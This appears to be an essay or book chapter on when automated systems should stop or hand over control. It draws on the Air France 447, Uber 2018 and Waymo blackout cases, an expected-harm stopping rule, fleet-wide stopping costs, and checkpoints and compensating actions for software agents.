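An autopilot can stop safely in flight as long as somebody else can fly the aircraft. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, as designed, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

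*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators BEA, describes a fault that should have been manageable. None of the three speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute, and a standard procedure told pilots what pitch and thrust to hold in the meantime. The two copilots recognised that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It stalled and fell into the sea about three and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

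The designers had treated a competent crew as the safe state, but nobody had prepared this crew for the handover. The copilots had never practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. No message on the aircraft's monitoring display clearly indicated that the measured speeds disagreed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The warning also cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated its measurements of the wing's angle as invalid.

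The flight director, which displays bars that guide the pilot's steering, kept running, though the bars disappeared and reappeared several times. The BEA thinks they may have persuaded the crew that their inputs were right. An automatic system that hands over control should therefore withdraw any advice that depends on the data it has rejected. Instead of handing over control, the autopilot could perhaps have held a fixed pitch and thrust until the airspeed readings agreed again, since neither requires an airspeed reading, although turbulence would have made that harder.

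### The cost of false alarms

Designers who worry about needless stops often add a delay so that the system can check whether the danger is real. Uber's test car had one in the fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, in which its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains what the car did once it finally recognised the emergency:

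| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 43 mph | The system recognises an emergency and starts a one-second "action suppression" |
| 0.2 seconds | 41 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

During the one-second suppression, the system held back its braking while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over, but it did not alert her when the suppression began. She was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

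By then the car could no longer stop in time within the system's braking limit of 7 m/s². But if the brakes had acted instantly at that limit when the emergency began, the car would have hit the pedestrian at under 20 mph. Braking a second later would have reduced the speed only to about 37 mph. Besides the delay, another obstacle was that Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften a collision it could not prevent. Uber changed this after the crash.

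The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. Uber's concern about false alarms was also reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times, though the NTSB does not report how many of these crashes followed unnecessary braking. The mistake was treating hard braking and doing nothing as the only choices for that second. An immediate alert would have done almost no harm if the alarm was false.

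### A rule for stopping

These trade-offs fit a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the system has made an error, H the harm if it continues with that error, and S the expected harm of stopping. If continuing without an error does no harm, the system should stop when

pH > S, or equivalently p > S/H.

Suppose a robotaxi at a junction is unsure whether it has read the traffic lights correctly. If it has misread them and drives on, the average harm is 1,000 units. Stopping briefly on a quiet street does 5 units of harm by delaying people. The car should therefore stop if the chance of an error is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%. At a 1% chance, for example, driving on does 10 units of harm on average, compared with 5 for stopping.

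If the same doubt arises on a motorway, where a following car might hit a stationary one, stopping could do 50 units of harm. The threshold for stopping rises to 5%, so at 1% doubt the car should keep going, perhaps to the next exit. When stopping does as much harm as the error, the threshold reaches 100% and no amount of doubt justifies a stop. The last working unit on Ariane 5 was in roughly this position.

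Responses that do less harm should have lower thresholds. If an alert does 0.1 units of harm and lets an operator prevent half of the 1,000 units, it is worth giving at any probability above 0.02%, at least until alerts become so frequent that the operator learns to ignore them.

The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate. An overconfident system will underestimate p and continue when it should stop. Designers can just as easily underestimate S, especially if they work it out for one machine at a time.

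### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo robotaxis stalled across the city, and some stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other cars to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

The cars treated a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests formed a backlog.

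Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute from cars, so together they can handle 40. On a normal day they receive 10 a minute, and cars hardly wait. If a blackout raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 requests a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each car is still following the same rule, but a stop now lasts far longer than the designers assumed.

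Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The requests rose well above normal levels at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so fewer than 64 required somebody to retrieve the vehicle. The 1,593 stops include some for ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the number caused by dark signals.

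However, the share of stops that ended well is a poor measure of the harm, because a car that drives on after 20 minutes has still blocked a junction for that long. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and at least once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The same event that stopped the company's cars also overloaded its helpers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

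Stopped cars also block each other. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, pointed to images of this happening with robotaxis, which may require someone to free particular cars first. An approach that treats each car as independent does not account for this.

The stopping rule can include it. Keep the earlier figures, with a 1% chance of an error, so that each car does 10 units of expected harm by continuing and 5 by stopping alone. Now suppose that every pair of stopped cars adds another 0.2 units, because each makes the other's blockage last longer. With 100 cars in the same position, the totals are:

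| Cars that stop | Harm from stopping | Expected harm from continuing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 185 | 750 | 935 |
| All 100 | 1,490 | 0 | 1,490 |

A single car should stop, but if all 100 stop, they do about 50% more harm than if none had. Stopping about 25 does the least harm overall, preferably those that can wait out of the way. No car can work this out from its own sensors, so the operator has to set the threshold for the fleet. The harm of continuing can also grow with the number of cars, as it would if a shared error sent all 100 into a flooded underpass.

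The best remedy is often to remove the uncertainty that the cars share. After the outage, Waymo added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark a whole region as having a blackout. One person can then reduce the uncertainty for every car in the region, so fewer cars need to send requests. Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for the agency's rule-making to address. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

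Later events support Koopman's concern, because fleets have since stopped for reasons that a blackout marker would not cover:

- On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reports. Caixin Global (2026) attributes this to safety stops after a suspected system failure, with minor collisions but no injuries.
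- During San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, Waymo cars idled in gridlock until their batteries ran out, and then blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. A stopped electric car is therefore in a stable state only while its battery lasts.
- In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in flooded streets in the same city, as Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) relates.

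After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor asked California for statewide standards on how autonomous vehicles should behave during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Stopping an agent halfway

Stopping a software agent isn't always safe. A halted program doesn't block a road, but it can leave a job half done. Suppose an agent has to register a customer for a conference, book a flight and then book a hotel. If the harness halts it after the second step, the customer may have a flight but no hotel room.

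A database can avoid this with the transactions Gray described, by undoing all the steps of an unfinished job. The agent's harness cannot do the same here because the conference, airline and hotel each keep their own records, so it needs two other tools.

The first is a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the agent's plan, messages and files from which it can resume. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but not the outside world. If the copy dates from before the flight booking, the restored agent has no record of the booking and may buy a second ticket. Wang and colleagues note that agents restored by current software can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. The idempotency keys that normally prevent duplicates may also fail, because the model rewrites the request and a key based on the new wording may not match the original key. A harness can avoid this by basing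 the key on the step, such as "hotel for trip 17", instead of the request's text.

Checkpoints also preserve any mistake that the agent made before saving. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 95 failed runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In 92, the agents never changed a shared or outside system, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often a checkpoint is enough for agents that make payments or send messages.

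The second tool is a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets a completed one, such as a refund for a payment. Database engineers call a series of steps with matching compensations a *saga*. A harness could run one as follows:

1. Before each step, it records what it is about to do and how to offset it.
2. After the step, it records the confirmation.
3. If the job stops, it asks the outside service whether any step without a confirmation succeeded.
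4. It then either finishes the remaining steps or offsets the completed ones, starting with the latest.

Ordinary code should do this work where possible, because the model may still hold the false belief that made the job stop.

The order of the steps affects how much it costs to stop. Suppose cancelling the conference registration is free, cancelling the flight costs $50, and the $300 hotel booking is non-refundable. If the agent books them in that order, stopping before it books the hotel costs at most $50. If it books the hotel first, stopping immediately afterwards costs $300.

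The stopping rule also helps in deciding where to put a check. Suppose the agent has booked the flight but is unsure of the hotel dates. Asking the customer costs perhaps $5 of their time, and a wrong booking costs $300, so asking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 5/300, or about 1.7%. Once the agent has paid for the hotel, asking can no longer save the $300. Checks are therefore most valuable just before steps that the harness cannot offset.

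Compensation rarely restores the original situation exactly. A refund may take days and leave the customer overdrawn until it arrives, and people who read a mistaken email will still remember it after an apology. A cancellation can also fail, in which case the harness has to retry it or pass the problem to a person.

Those people can become a bottleneck, as Waymo's remote workers did. Suppose a change to an airline's website makes 500 booking agents pause and ask for help, and two employees can each answer 20 requests an hour. The last customer waits twelve and a half hours, and the fare may be gone by then. If the harness detects that all 500 agents are asking the same question, one answer can release them all, but a wrong answer would then affect all 500 customers.
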